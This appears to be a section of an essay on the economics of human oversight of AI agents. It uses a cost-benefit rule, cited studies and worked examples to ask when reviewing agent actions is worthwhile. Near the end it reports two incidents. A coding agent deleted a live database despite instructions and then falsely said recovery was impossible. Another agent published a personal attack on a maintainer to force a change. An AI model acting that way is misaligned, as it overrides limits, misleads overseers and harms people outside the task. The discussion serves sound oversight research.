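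On any of these accounts, the reviewers needed to know when the intelligence was collected and whether anyone had checked it since. They also needed the time and authority to remove the target. They could not have learned that the building was a school from knowing how a language model works. Software could block a strike until someone had confirmed the age of the data, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

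## Working out how much interpretability a task needs

The law sets minimum duties, but it doesn't settle whether examining a machine's reasons for two more minutes is worth the time. A rough calculation can help, such as the rule below. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented except for three catch rates from Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

### When a review pays

Let *p* be the chance that an action contains a harmful error, *L* the cost of that error, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches it in time, and *c* the cost of reviewing. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A review removes a share *d* of that loss, so it pays when

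*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to change a company's customer database. One change in 1,000 does harm, at an average cost of $10,000, so the expected loss is $10 per change. If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and a review takes two minutes, the reviewer has to catch more than 20% of harmful errors for the review to save more than it costs. The testers caught 13.6%, so a reviewer like them would spend $2 to prevent $1.36 of loss.

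Interpretability affects the rule mainly through *d*. A display that raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% would prevent $5 of loss, which is $3.64 more than review prevents without it. The added reading time would reduce that gain. The $3.64 also overstates the display's value, because review isn't worth doing at a 13.6% catch rate. Compared with no review, review with the display gains $3 before the added reading time is counted, so the display must add less than three minutes of reading.

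A display can also help by saving time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the rule, such a display lowers *c* and leaves *d* unchanged. If it cut the review to one minute, even a 13.6% catch rate would be enough.

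In the last of their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much reward people would give up for an explanation. They offered 76 participants a choice between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward for a maze that also came with an explanation. Participants valued explanations about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and valued a highlighted path about 19 credits more than a written explanation. These values reflect how much effort people feel an explanation saves, which may differ from how many errors it helps them catch.

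An explanation can add very little once an automatic check has run. If the check stops 89% of harmful changes, $1.10 of expected loss remains, and even a perfect reviewer could save no more than that. People in Anthropic's test caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. At that rate, a review after the check is worth about 6 cents. Spending two minutes on it would be justified only if a harmful error cost at least about $350,000.

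### Changing the assumptions

The rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million exactly like a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, since the expected loss is $10 in both cases. A firm worth $5 million can't treat them alike, because the larger loss would bankrupt it. If its agents made 1,000 changes a day that each carried the one-in-a-million risk, it would have about a 31% chance of ruin within a year. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) works out how to insure agents and adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Its rule is otherwise much the same, with intervention justified when the expected loss avoided is at least the cost of intervening. On 1,000 recorded coding tasks, the paper's rule limited the worst losses as well as a panel of AI reviewers did, with 18.8% of tasks reviewed instead of 51.3%. The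 paper's dollar figures are estimates based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims for agents.

Xu and colleagues also score an action that only reads data as harmless, however uncertain the agent is. Operators can apply the same principle by making actions reversible, and a tested backup may do more good than any explanation. If the backup turns a $10,000 loss into an hour's work at $60, the expected loss falls from $10 to 6 cents, which is too little to justify a two-minute review.

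Operators rarely know *p*. A record of 1,000 clean runs is consistent with any error rate up to about 0.3%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $0 to $30. If it is $30, a $2 review pays for itself by catching about 7% of errors, but if it is below $2, the review can't pay for itself even by catching them all. Testing can narrow the range, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and that thorough tests of multi-step work are too expensive for most organisations.

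One response is to review more actions at the start and use the results to estimate the agent's success rate. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimate after each success or failure. An agent that starts with 9 successes in 10 has an estimated success rate of 90%, which rises to 98% after 40 straight successes. This works well for common errors, but telling an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 5,000 would require reviewing thousands of actions.

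The error rate can also change during a task. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, labelled errors in 163 recorded coding sessions and examined 9,017 decisions from an agent benchmark. In both sets, they predicted errors better when they took earlier errors into account. Errors might cluster only because the task is hard, but the operator has reason to look more closely either way. If one error raises the chance of an error in the next change to 1 in 100, the expected loss from that change is $100, and a $2 review breaks even if it catches 2% of errors.

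Now suppose 1,000 copies of the agent are about to make the same change, and either all of them are wrong or none is. The total expected loss is still $10,000, but it now comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million. Xu and colleagues show that an insurer cannot average such a risk away by covering more copies. However, a reviewer can check one copy's change while the others wait. Even at a catch rate of 13.6%, that single $2 review prevents $1,360 of expected loss. Understanding the model itself also helps most in this case, because a developer who finds the fault once can remove it from every copy.

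False alarms make review more expensive. If the reviewer wrongly stops 1% of harmless changes and each stop costs $50, reviewing costs another 50 cents per change and the required catch rate rises from 20% to 25%. False alarms also tire people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When 64% of a set of 125 risky-looking actions went to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When all 125 went to the reviewer, 57% got through. That result follows from the assumed fatigue. Nobody has yet measured how reliability declines in people who review agents, though the testers' falling catch rate also suggests that it does.

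Review can have benefits beyond the current action. At a 13.6% catch rate, the review in the example falls 64 cents short of paying for itself. If one review in 500 also reveals a flaw whose repair prevents $400 of later losses, that adds an average of 80 cents per review, which more than covers the shortfall. Reviewers may also improve. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls with tiredness. But finding the same flaw a second time teaches little, so these benefits favor reviewing a sample of actions rather than all of them.

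### Published models of supervision

Engineers have long made calculations of this kind. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones.

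In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule one. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it acted, and in between it asked the user. Horvitz noted that the thresholds should shift with the user's attention, since an unwanted action is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work. In the database example, an interruption that tripled the cost of a review to $6 would raise the required catch rate from 20% to 60%, so waiting for a quiet moment could help as much as improving the display.

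Several recent models assume, in effect, that a reviewer catches every error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the harm from leaving it unreviewed, which grows as errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When the harm per action is only a third of the review cost, a direct comparison of the two would favor no review, but accounting for the spread of errors raises the recommended share to about a fifth of actions. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds the cost of passing decisions to a person to a penalty for errors in unreviewed decisions. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, assuming they catch all of them overstates the value of review about sevenfold.

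*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for errors that remain after review. If *r* is the chance that a reviewed entry is still wrong, review is worthwhile when *p* > *r* + *c*/*L*. With the numbers from the database example, *r* must be below 0.0008, meaning that review must catch more than 20% of errors.

Zhou and colleagues study when a user should check an agent's work on a task with many steps. Small error rates add up over a long task, and a user who checks only at the end may have to redo most of the work. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks at points calculated by a model cut the average completion time by 13.5%. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but slightly lengthened the task when it came late. The model counts only time and assumes that the user can recognise an error and have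 the agent redo the work. In the researchers' pilot, users failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. For high-stakes actions, the researchers suggest exploring compulsory checks, however accurate the agent seems.

The closest published work to the rule is *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which lets the catch rate depend on the worker's effort and separates the worker's loss from the employer's. Suppose the worker would bear only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss. The worker's expected loss is then $1, so a $2 review isn't worthwhile for them even if it catches everything, but the employer would want a review from anyone who catches more than 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about programmers, for whom a shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

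Huang and colleagues also find that two workers who differ slightly in how well they check may behave in opposite ways, one verifying the AI's work and the other accepting it unread. Better AI can therefore make some workers less valuable to their employer by leading them to delegate without checking.

| Model | Reviewer's mistakes | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Parasuraman | Misses and false alarms | Set for each kind of wrong decision |
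| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | None | Grows with the share of unreviewed actions |
| *The Stochastic Gap* | None | A fixed penalty |
| *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* | Some errors remain after review | A fixed loss |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Time to find the error and redo the work |
| Huang and colleagues | Misses, which fall with effort | Different for worker and employer |
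| Yan and colleagues | Checking makes follow-on errors rarer but does not end them | Lost quality, less predictable results and more errors |
| Turan | Misses, which rise with tiredness | 50 times the cost of a false alarm for the worst actions |

The assumptions in a model like this can matter more than the mathematics. In simulations by Yan and colleagues that began with the AI in charge, the best policy they found kept a person in control 46% of the time. That share fell to 1% when errors were half as contagious and rose to 74% when they were one and a half times as contagious. Nobody has measured how contagious errors are in most workplaces, so a company could justify almost any level of supervision by changing that assumption.

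### Where the rule breaks down

The rule also assumes that a company can buy attention by the minute. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) instead gives each task separate budgets for money, risk and human attention. Two reviewers who each work eight hours have 960 minutes a day. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and each takes two minutes to review, more than half will go unreviewed, even if every review would save more than it costs. As with fan-out, the limit is the operator's time. The reviewers should start with the checks that prevent the most loss per minute, so a one-minute check that prevents $5 of loss comes before a ten-minute check that prevents $20.

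Some losses have no agreed size. When Turan had three AI personas stand in for human reviewers and label the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, the personas agreed only moderately. Other losses fall on people the operator never meets, and an operator who counts only their own losses will set *L* too low. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends focusing on uncertain cases, on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and on actions that affect anyone other than the person who delegated the task.

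### Four tasks compared

| Task | What the operator most needs to see | What can replace understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | The record of where each one went | A look through the albums and a way to undo the sorting |
| Editing code under version control | Each action, as a list of changed lines | Automated tests, saved earlier versions and no access to live systems |
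| Sending an email in someone's name | The single action: the exact text and the recipients | The sender's own reading, or fixed templates for routine messages |
| Engaging a target | The record of the evidence, and the plan's limits on place and time | Tests in similar conditions and independent confirmation of the target |

If a sorting program puts one photograph in 20 in the wrong album and each mistake costs 10 cents in search time, the expected loss on 1,000 photographs is $5. That justifies at most five minutes of checking. People can check pictures at a glance, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives as a reason why image generation was among the first successful uses of AI. Nobody needs to know how the program recognises a beach. The operator would need to understand more if the program also deleted duplicates, but keeping deleted pictures for a month would solve most of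 that problem.

Version control stores earlier versions of code, so a programmer can undo a bad edit. If one edit in ten is bad and each bad edit wastes half an hour of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, the expected loss is $3 per edit. Tests that catch 80% of bad edits reduce that to 60 cents, enough to justify about half a minute of reading. Releasing code to customers can justify a longer review. If 1 release in 100 still contains a fault that would cost $10,000, a half-hour review is worth its $30 cost as long as it catches more than 30% of such faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates these two stages by having agents submit their changes for review and preventing them from writing to the live database or publishing a page.

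That separation matters because version control does not restore lost data. Yan and colleagues recount how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Fixed limits also help. Anthropic designed its automatic check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

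An email is quick to check and hard to take back. The sender knows the recipient and the message's purpose, and so can judge the text without knowing how the model wrote it. If 1 in 100 emails would do $500 of harm and the sender catches 80% of those, half a minute of reading costs 50 cents and prevents an average of $4 of loss per email. This calculation understates the case for asking first, because it leaves out the harm of sending without permission. The students whose agent emailed a professor objected even though most of them thought the text was fine, so sending without permission did some harm every time.

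Messages can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic (2026), in a post on agent misbehaviour, describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Requiring a person to approve anything published under a new heading or sent to a new recipient would probably have stopped this, without anyone needing to understand the agent's reasoning.

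The rule gives no usable threshold for engaging a target, because no payment makes up for killing the wrong people. It can still show the scale of the problem. If planners strike 1,000 targets, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 63%. As at Minab, the reviewer mainly needs to know how old the evidence is and who has confirmed it, and following a network's calculations would not reveal that.

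Nothing in the table can replace confirming a target chosen in advance. If nobody has time to confirm it, the strike should wait. Defence against incoming missiles is different because waiting can also kill people and a reviewer may have only seconds, so the checking has to happen before anyone switches the system on.
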